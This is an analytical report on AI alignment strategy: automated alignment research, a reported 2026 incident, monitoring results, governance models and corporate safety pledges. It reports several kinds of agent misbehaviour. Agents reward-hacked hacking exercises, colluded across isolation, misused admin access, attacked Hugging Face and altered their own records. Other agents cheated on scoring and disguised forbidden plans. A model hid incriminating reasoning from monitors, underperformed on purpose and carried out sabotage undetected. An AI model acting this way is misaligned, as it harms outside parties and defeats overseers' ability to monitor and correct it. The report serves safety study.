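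In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a much larger test. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures in small, publicly available models, one failure at a time. Four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results. A monitoring agent rejected any method that trained on the tests or copied a stronger model's answers.

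The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model starts at 0.6 on a test with a maximum of 1, and training raises it to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, which the researchers combined using a geometric mean so that a method couldn't score well while neglecting one of them. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third, it scores 43 per cent, although the ordinary average is 63 per cent. If it achieves nothing on the third test, it scores zero.

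| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it has otherwise shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
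| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
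| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each of the ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they helped in almost every case under Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to try to make another misbehave. The improvements therefore extended beyond the tests the agents had worked with. This required several different tests, because training against only one didn't produce an improvement that carried over.

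Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, each of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model fees, plus computing costs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

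The humans were at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure. Comparing their best results therefore reveals little about who is more skilled. On deception, the average human idea closed 20 per cent of the gap, while the agents closed 85 per cent on average across several runs. But according to Anthropic's summary, the agents' lead over the *best* human idea was only 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and see the results as support for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

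Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results. The agents mostly refined published techniques, which is useful work but isn't the discovery of a new theory. On sycophancy, the failure they reduced least, 98 per cent of their proposals used one published method, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

The fixes may also have made the models less capable. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because its samples were too small to distinguish such drops from chance, so the check rules out a collapse in capability but not a moderate loss. Anthropic's summary states that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but Chen and colleagues are more cautious about this.

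Another experiment comes closer to Aschenbrenner's worry about a model aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, Opus was barely more capable than Sonnet, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on the researchers' capability index. Sonnet was also trying to improve the Petri score directly, whereas the main experiment had used Petri as an independent test.

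A monitor found 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts by agents in the main experiment. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in 8, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

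Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which automated alignment could fail. Agents can't measure their progress on a failure so new or rare that no test for it exists. Some failures may appear only after days of work, which would slow each experiment and let capability improve faster than alignment. And an agent that tries harder to score well could manipulate the tests. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

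### The attack on Hugging Face

Something close to all three problems had already happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

The most detailed account of their reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they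 could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions.

The agents were trying to pass the exercises. Within hours they had found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so an agent could have received full marks by handing in an answer it had worked out without doing the task.

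METR used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around the time recruitment peaked. The AI labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as interested in helping other agents, though METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours joined anyway. At least one agent refused, describing the activity as malicious.

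Some agents also altered records of their own actions, although METR found that they tried this only on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the activity came from a highly persistent model that OpenAI used internally, and about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack was a case of reward hacking, the same failure on which the automated researchers had closed 96 per cent of the gap. They had done so on a very small model with a fixed set of tests, whereas the agents in the attack worked for days alongside hundreds of others. The attack is therefore strong evidence that success on the tests doesn't establish success in general. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the agents were trying to get a good score, investigators could read their reasoning, and Hugging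 Face could lock them out.

The events before the attack are more troubling for anyone who hopes to learn by trial and error. In late June, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and used it to leave each other messages. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the vulnerability that had given the agents access, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were messaging each other again. The fix had not changed whatever in the agents led them to misuse the system.

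METR couldn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside the agreed scope. Without knowing the cause, it's hard to tell whether better training would have prevented attacks of this kind or only this one. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

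### Better behaviour and better hiding

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But after the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers then varied how much the models reasoned about being tested. The more the models did this, the less often they took covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests.

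Suppose a model breaks the rules 10 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it takes it to be a test. If it recognizes half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5 per cent. If training makes it recognize 96 per cent of them, they will measure 0.4 per cent, even though the model behaves just as badly in real use. The 2025 study doesn't show that anything so extreme happened, but testers need some way to rule it out. When working on Opus 4.8 and the larger open models, Chen and colleagues made a start by rejecting methods that increased awareness of testing.

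OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at staying within the limits of its tasks. But it was harder to monitor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

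The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often monitors catch it. Half as many flags could mean that the model misbehaves half as often, or that it misbehaves just as often and monitors catch half as large a share. OpenAI believes that Astra is better aligned. It points out that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which people told the model to evade, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. This is a reasonable reading, but as models get better at hiding misbehaviour, a low number of flags becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour, even if the behaviour has improved. OpenAI accepts that it needs ways of checking alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

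### What could settle the argument

Critics of the experimental approach say that fixing visible failures reveals little about a system that can hide its failures. Researchers correct what they notice, so training may remove the obvious misbehaviour and leave the rest. The critics also say that people would get no second try with a system powerful enough to prevent correction.

Experiments can study hidden misbehaviour directly. One team can train a secret flaw into a model and ask a second team to find it. The first team knows the flaw is there, so nobody will mistake a failed search for a safe model. OpenAI's tests of Astra had the same advantage, since the testers knew what they had asked it to hide, but the results weren't reassuring.

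A failure that allows no second try is harder to study. The usual reply is that methods can improve along with models. Each generation would help align a successor only slightly stronger than itself, so researchers would never have to rely on methods developed for much weaker systems. Anthropic's experiment with Sonnet and Opus is an early trial of this idea. But small errors could build up. If each handover has a 99 per cent chance of preserving what matters, the chance that twenty handovers all succeed is about 82 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it falls to about 36 per cent. These figures assume that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

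One reader of Aschenbrenner's essay made a similar point about evolution. Each generation of our fish ancestors had offspring much like itself, but people now care about things no fish ever cared about. The comparison is imperfect because developers, unlike the fish, can check each new model against their original aims as well as against the previous model, provided they can still tell what the new model is doing.

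The experimental view would be less credible if methods that worked on one generation of models repeatedly stopped working on the next, if improvements disappeared when developers trained the models further, or if teams found fewer and fewer of the planted flaws as models became more capable. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is one such decline in the flaws found, and a second would be more informative than another good score on a familiar test.

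The theory-first view should lose support if people and weaker models can reliably find planted flaws in much stronger models, and if the repairs last. Its defenders could reply, perhaps correctly, that no such result applies to a system able to take over, but they would then need to explain what changes at that point and why nobody would see signs of it earlier. Their case would be much stronger if a theory predicted something about trained models that experimenters didn't expect. Thornley's work on shutdown is a modest example of how theory and experiment can help each other. Theorems suggested which preferences to aim for, and experiments tested whether training could produce them.

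The evidence so far suggests that researchers can make a lot of technical progress without a theory of intelligence. This is stronger evidence against the mathematical part of the diagnosis than against the necessity claim, because nobody has tried the methods behind this progress on a system that could successfully resist correction.

The experiments also affect how much an extra researcher contributes. If agents can search for training methods at a few dollars an hour, another person who proposes such methods adds less than before. Someone who notices a new kind of failure, or designs a good test for it, may add more. Time also matters more, because to learn from a failure, researchers have to find its cause before the same kind of system runs again. OpenAI allowed its July experiments to restart three days after the outage, and more alignment researchers elsewhere would not have made the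 company wait longer.

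## How governance changes the chance of success

Governance can give people more time to solve technical problems. When OpenAI's agents kept misusing the company's systems in July, investigators had three days before the restart to find out why. A law forbidding a restart until someone had explained the misuse would have given them longer, although they would still have had to find the explanation themselves. People who think governance has little to offer often overlook this kind of help. They argue that nobody can build advanced AI safely without solving certain technical problems, that governance work cannot solve those problems, and that it therefore does little to make advanced AI safe.

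The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, even if both are true. Like the drug in the medical example, a solution to alignment helps only if researchers find it in time and the people able to build dangerous systems use it. Governance work can affect both conditions. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, one reader asked him to split his pessimism into similar parts: how soon AGI would arrive, whether researchers would have a promising method by then, and whether everyone would use it. The answer matters because someone who is pessimistic mainly about time has a strong reason to want a delay. A colleague replied that Yudkowsky seemed more confident that alignment is hard than he was about when AGI would arrive.

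### A model with three numbers

The formula below is original to this report and its inputs are invented, so it illustrates how the parts of the argument fit together but can't be used to predict anything.

chance of success = *a* × (1 − e^(−*rT*))

*T* is the length of the window in years, *a* is the chance of adoption, and e is about 2.718. *r* is the yearly rate at which a solution may arrive. If *r* is 0.05, researchers who haven't yet found a solution have about a 5 per cent chance of finding one in the next year. The part in brackets is the chance that a solution arrives before the window closes. We assume the necessity claim for the sake of argument, so only a solution that arrives in time and is adopted counts as success.

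If *r* is 0.05, *T* is five years and *a* is 0.5, the chance that a solution arrives in time is 22 per cent, and the chance that it arrives in time and everyone uses it is 11 per cent.

| What changes | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% |
| Research goes twice as fast | 20% |
| The window is twice as long | 20% |
| Adoption is certain | 22% |
| Research goes twice as fast and the window is twice as long | 32% |
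| The window is twice as long and adoption is certain | 39% |

Doubling the window has the same effect as doubling the speed of research, because only the product of *r* and *T* matters. In the last row, the chance of success more than triples even though research goes no faster.

Being very pessimistic about the technical problem is not a reason to favour research. If *r* is only 0.001, the chance of success is about 0.25 per cent. Doubling *a*, *r* or *T* raises it to about 0.5 per cent, because a chance this low is nearly equal to *a* × *r* × *T*.

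Two things are *complements* if having more of one makes the other more valuable, like left and right shoes, and *substitutes* if it makes the other less valuable, like tea and coffee. In this model, adoption and research are always complements. Time and research speed are complements as long as *rT* is less than 1. Doubling *r* from 0.05 to 0.1 adds 9 percentage points to the chance of success if the window is five years, but 12 if it is ten. When research is fast enough that *rT* exceeds 1, they become substitutes. Doubling *r* from 0.5 to 1 adds about 4 points with a five-year window and only 0.3 with a ten-year one. People who believe the technical problem is hard therefore have more reason to want a delay alongside the research than people who believe it is easy.

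### When an extra year helps most

The next table keeps the five-year window and the 50 per cent chance of adoption, and varies only *r*.

| *r* | Chance of success | Percentage points added by a sixth year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |

If *r* is 0, no finite delay helps, because researchers won't find a solution however long they have. If *r* is 1, they will almost certainly find one within five years, so delay adds almost nothing. Guaranteeing that it is adopted would then raise the chance of success from 50 to 99 per cent.

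A small extension of the window raises the chance of success at a rate of *a* × *r* × e^(−*rT*) per year. The rate depends on *r* because extra time helps only if research makes progress. The last factor is the chance that nobody has found a solution by the end of the original window, since the extension isn't needed if someone has. As *r* rises, the last factor shrinks, and the product is largest when *r* = 1/*T*. For a five-year window, this means an *r* of 0.2 and an average wait of five years for a solution. Delay is therefore most valuable to someone who expects research to take about as long as the time available.

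Few people can be sure what *r* is. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to be 0, 0.2 or 1. A sixth year still adds an average of 1.2 percentage points to the chance of success. This person could dismiss delay altogether only if they were nearly certain that the problem is either impossible to solve or about to be solved. Near-certainty that it is impossible would be an equally good reason to dismiss research.

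### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes that research has the same chance of success each year, regardless of earlier progress. But research often has to happen in sequence. Suppose a solution needs four discoveries, each of which builds on the one before and takes five years on average. The average wait is 20 years, the same as when *r* is 0.05, but the chance of finishing is only 2 per cent within five years and 14 per cent within ten. Doubling the window from five years to ten therefore makes a timely solution more than seven times as likely, compared with less than twice as likely in the original model.

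Making every step twice as fast would help just as much, but extra staff may not achieve that if nobody knows the second question until somebody has answered the first. The reader who questioned Yudkowsky about his pessimism argued that there would have to be a special reason to expect almost certain failure even with a hundred times as many people working on alignment. One such reason could be that the research has to be done in long sequences of steps.

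A delay could also slow the research it was supposed to help. In the discussion of *Reshaping the AI Industry* (Ruthenis, 2022), one reader suggested that alignment research may need big budgets and well-equipped laboratories, because good machine-learning research happens at the cutting edge. Suppose a halt adds five years to the window, but *r* is only 0.01 during those years because there are no new models to study. The chance of success is then 13 per cent instead of 20. If the halt instead comes when the available models are so informative that *r* is 0.2 while it lasts, the chance is 36 per cent. This is an argument for a late halt, although waiting for the most informative moment risks missing it.

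Computing power may also grow during a halt. Suppose developers are five years from a dangerous system and stop for five years, but chips improve so much that the developers then need two years to finish instead of five. The halt has added only two years, but it still raises the chance of success from 11 to 15 per cent. A halt wouldn't normally bring the danger forward, because developers who had never stopped would have had the same chips.

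Cheaper computing makes it harder to get every developer to adopt the solution, because more people can build dangerous systems. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of using the solution, the chance that all of them use it is 73 per cent with three developers and 35 per cent with ten. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this objection to Ruthenis, who had argued that humanity would survive if the AI industry took the risk seriously. Wentworth thought the industry's caution would only buy time, because sooner or later somebody would build an unsafe AI in a basement.

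AI itself may speed up safety research. If *r* starts at 0.05 and doubles every two years, a sixth year adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 2. But the same systems can also help developers build more capable models. If they make both kinds of work twice as fast, *r* doubles and *T* halves, so the chance of success doesn't change. AI research assistants improve the odds only if they speed up safety research more than they speed up the development of more capable models. Governance work can also affect this by influencing what developers use the assistants for.

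Technical work can also affect *T* and *a*, which governance work aims to raise, as well as *r*. Ruthenis imagines a clever alignment solution that adds 10 per cent to the computing needed to train a model, and doubts that the whole industry would use it. Researchers who reduced the extra computing to 1 per cent would be raising *a*. Technical work can also shorten the window. Wentworth thinks alignment and capabilities are so closely related that any group able to solve the hard parts of alignment would also be far ahead in building powerful systems. A discovery that makes safety research 10 per cent faster but shortens the window by 10 per cent doesn't increase the amount of safety research done before the window closes.

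Persuading people can speed up research. Ruthenis put the ratio of safety research to other AI research at 1 to 49. If that was right, persuading about one in 49 of the other researchers to switch would have doubled the number working on safety. Other obstacles raised in the discussion have little to do with persuasion. One reader pointed out that doctoral students need a publishable result within a year or so, which makes AI safety a risky choice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought that other researchers neglected some promising alignment methods partly for lack of standard tests and, until recently, enough computing power. Universities and funders could help with all of these obstacles.

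### When one can replace the other

A lasting ban is the one case in which governance replaces a technical solution, because nobody needs to know how to align a superintelligence that is never built. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it includes only solutions that people find and use. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a permanent ban, and the original 11 per cent chance of success if there isn't one. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.11, or about 29 per cent. If alignment is impossible, only the ban can prevent catastrophe, so the overall chance is 20 per cent.

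This would mean giving up whatever good an aligned superintelligence could have done. The ban would also have to last, which depends on how well governments can enforce it. If it eventually collapses, it has only caused a long delay. Suppose it collapses at a rate of 2 per cent a year and somebody builds a dangerous system immediately afterwards. If *r* is 0.05, the chance that researchers find a solution first is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.02), or 71 per cent. If the ban has a 50 per cent chance of being adopted, the overall chance of success is 36 per cent. That is more than three times the original figure, but it would be zero if *r* were zero.

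Some people think a technical solution could replace governance. The first team with an aligned superintelligence could tell it to stop anyone from building an unaligned one, so nobody would have to persuade the other teams to adopt anything. Yudkowsky calls an act that achieves this a *pivotal act*. One reader of Ruthenis guessed that the machine would watch everybody and intervene when necessary. Another was so alarmed by the idea of a small group having that much power that they preferred to risk other routes to safety.

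This is the best argument for the premise that adoption needs little help from governance, but it depends heavily on who has the machine. In a separate online exchange, one participant argued that either a complete technical solution or competent global governance would mostly be enough, and trusted researchers at the leading laboratories to use their power well. Another thought that trust was quite a gamble, and a third expected both the technical solution and governance to fall far short of perfection. I find the third view the most convincing. A perfect solution and a perfect ban might be substitutes, but a partial solution is more useful when people have time to improve it, and a temporary ban is more useful when researchers make progress during it.

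### Measuring progress in odds

Someone who puts the chance of success at 50 per cent and someone who puts it at one in a thousand will disagree about how much good any project does, even if they agree about what it would achieve. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay largely avoids this problem by using *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit to the log-odds. In the essay's example, a project that doubles a chance of survival so small that it rounds to 0 per cent adds about one bit.

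In the discussion that followed, Christiano imagined that he put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Yudkowsky put it at 99 per cent, and that researchers then had a smashing success on a problem both men considered extremely important. Christiano's estimate might fall by half, to 10 per cent, and Yudkowsky's by about a hundredth, to 98 per cent. But Christiano's odds of survival would go from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, and Yudkowsky's from 1 to 99 to 1 to 49. Both would slightly more than double, a gain of just over one bit. The two men would therefore agree about how much the research helped, despite disagreeing about the initial risk.

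Another reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Two people who learn that the first digit is 3 have made the same progress whether the lock has three dials or ten.

Log-odds are useful for choosing between projects, because people can compare a research grant with a campaign for a new law without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. They are less useful for deciding how much to sacrifice for safety. In Christiano's example, the same breakthrough prevents a catastrophe in ten cases out of a hundred by his estimate, but in only one by Yudkowsky's. People can also disagree about how many bits a project adds. In the model above, doubling a five-year window adds about one bit if *r* is 0.05 but only 0.02 bits if *r* is 1.

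Thomas Kwa described a case in which log-odds are exactly the right scale. In it, solving alignment requires research quality to exceed some threshold, and our uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal bell curve. More research shifts the whole curve toward higher quality, and each unit of improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, wherever the threshold is.

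If each unit of quality multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 and expected quality is five units below the threshold, the chance of success is 0.7 per cent, and one more unit raises it to 1.8 per cent. If expected quality is only two units below, one more unit raises the chance from 12 to 27 per cent. A delay that gives researchers time to improve their work has the same effect as better research. But Kwa's model leaves out adoption. If there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone uses the solution, no improvement in quality can raise the overall chance of success above 50 per cent.

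One reader objected that people who maximize their average log-odds will sometimes make survival less likely. For example, a gamble that is equally likely to produce a 0.1 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of survival gives a 0.55 per cent chance on average. That is better than a plan that gives a 0.5 per cent chance, but the gamble's average log-odds are lower. Yudkowsky replied that log-odds are a guide for the short term, when the chance of success is low and more opportunities will probably come along. Similarly, a gambler who expects to place many more bets is wise not to stake everything on one. Yudkowsky agreed that the probability itself is what matters in the long term.

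### How rivalry makes developers less careful

Developers may leave an existing safety solution unused because it slows them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

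A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on *enmity*, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. The cut also makes its AI 1 percentage point more dangerous, but this matters only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses about 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss for either team, both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal. The chance of disaster is then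 50 per cent. Each team would have done twice as well if both had chosen complete safety.

In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, each team chooses this level of safety, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1:

safety = µ / (number of teams × enmity)

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster when µ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge, so that there are fewer of them, and making agreements to take more care than competition would otherwise allow. All of this is governance work, and none of it requires a new discovery about AI.

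Technical work can help too. When µ is high, capability matters more and skipping precautions gives a team less of an advantage. If researchers halve the amount that precautions slow a team down, the effect is the same as doubling µ. For two teams with an enmity of 1, this reduces the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero.

Teams can become more dangerous when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. A law that made developers publish how close they were to a powerful system could therefore intensify a race. The result doesn't apply to a law that made them publish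 their precautions, because the model covers only information about capability.

The race model assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can be completely safe, so it covers whether teams use a solution, not whether anyone can find one. It also includes only one race, with one winner and no regulator. Still, its safety level can serve as *a* in the formula with three numbers. If *r* is 0.05 and the window is five years, the chance of success is 11 per cent with two bitter rivals, 4 per cent with five bitter rivals, and 22 per cent with two milder rivals whose enmity is 0.5.

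### Who is already doing the work

Even if research and governance matter equally, an extra person may do more good in one than in the other, depending partly on how many people already work on each. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted people in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one person.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical AI safety, including governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |

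These figures are rough. They rely on guesses about what share of some organizations' staff to include, and one reader thought they were probably a significant underestimate because dozens of organizations were missing. They also don't cover growth since 2025. But if they are even roughly right, the argument that hardly anyone works on governance has become much weaker, because the number of technical workers for every non-technical one fell from three in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025.

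The formula can be used to compare an extra governance worker with an extra researcher. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers. Adding one researcher to 600 then makes research one six-hundredth faster, which is worth as much as making the window one six-hundredth longer, or three days for a five-year window. To do as much good, an extra governance worker would have to delay dangerous AI by three days or raise the chance of adoption from 50 to about 50.07 per cent.

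If 500 governance workers each added three days, they would add about four years in total, which is a lot to expect from delay alone. But it is generous to assume that 600 researchers work twice as fast as 300. If doubling their number makes research only about 40 per cent faster, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, the target falls to a day and a half per worker. It falls further if AI agents can do much of what an extra researcher would have done.

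Averages also hide what each field lacks. One review of hiring needs found that technical research had a good supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them, and that policy work had less infrastructure for bringing people in. An experienced research manager might therefore speed up research by much more than one six-hundredth, and a new graduate by much less.

Personal skill can matter more than any of this. For someone whose research would be only a tenth as useful as the average, the three days become about seven hours. People may also be poor judges of where they are needed. A reader of Ruthenis suspected that arguments about AI risk mostly persuade people with technical skills, who then choose technical work because they are best at it and leave the organizing to others. But a talented programmer won't necessarily be good at politics. Another reader warned against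 trying to devise AI policy before meeting many people with experience of it, because a newcomer will at best waste time and may at worst attract the attention of powerful opponents. Such a person could easily shorten the window overall.

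## What corporate safety commitments have done

Competing companies have a reason to cut their precautions, but a company can try to commit itself by announcing in advance how careful it will be. Keeping that promise can lengthen the window or make adoption more likely without a new law. By late 2026 companies had made many such promises, and events had tested some of them.

### How a safety framework works

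Suppose a company worries that its next model could break into hospital computer systems. Its safety framework might have four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a typical hospital network without human help.
2. It tests for that capability. Engineers build copies of ten hospital networks, and a model that gets into three or more has crossed the line.
3. It requires a safeguard for any model over the line, such as a filter that blocks hacking requests.
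4. If the safeguard isn't ready, it holds the model back.

The second and third steps need technical knowledge. Even a test run in good faith can mislead. A model able to get into 40 per cent of such networks has a 17 per cent chance of getting into fewer than three of the ten, and so of staying under the line by luck. The model might also underperform on purpose, which GPT-6 Astra was able to do when testers pushed it to. The filter is little use unless engineers know how to build one that a patient hacker can't get round.

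The fourth step, leaving the model switched off, requires no discovery, only managers who will accept lost sales and perhaps a lost lead. It is also the only step that protects people when nobody knows how to build the safeguard. Its weakness is that the managers who would bear these losses usually also decide whether the filter is good enough, and they lose much less by believing in a doubtful filter than by cancelling a launch.

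### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as an attempt to deal with risks that don't exist when the company writes the policy but could emerge rapidly. The early versions followed the four steps closely. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability, set the safety and security measures that each level required, and committed Anthropic to a pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstrips its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

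Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. The company confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", even if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported a narrower change, in which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

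Both reasons concern the disadvantages of taking the fourth step. Neither reason is that tests had become more reliable or that safeguards had improved enough to make a pause unnecessary.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an insider who takes significant responsibility for the change, defends it. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But it also concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had promised to pause unconditionally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter on the post had spoken to Anthropic employees and never heard them describe the policy as conditional on what rivals did. The commenter argued that if it was conditional, the company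 could have written that into the policy directly.

The insider is right about the text, but the commenter has the stronger argument about what people could reasonably have believed. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge, or who argued against a law because companies had already bound themselves, was relying on the unconditional version. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety commitments.

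The exception for rivals also weakens the promise in a race, which is when the promise matters most. A company far ahead of everyone else can be careful without losing its lead, whether or not it has promised anything.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

Anthropic wrote its first framework on its own initiative. Most other developers published theirs after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, sixteen AI companies promised the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea that by the next summit, in February 2025, each would publish a framework for managing severe risks. The frameworks were to include "red lines" that the companies' models should not cross without adequate safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations signed later.

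A few days after that deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that the signatories had fallen short. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from most of the best-known developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Researchers who later assessed the published frameworks found twelve, so at least four signatories had not published one, which was the easiest part of the promise. The summit did not prompt all twelve, since Anthropic's policy is older.

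A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. The same researchers scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and at least one scored only 34 per cent. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, but it measures the quality of what companies wrote, not whether they would follow it when doing so became expensive.

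An earlier set of promises, which companies made to the White House in 2023, gives some evidence of how companies behave. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments using their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and scores varied widely. The scores leave out precautions that companies take but don't disclose. A company could also score highly without ever having had to delay a product.

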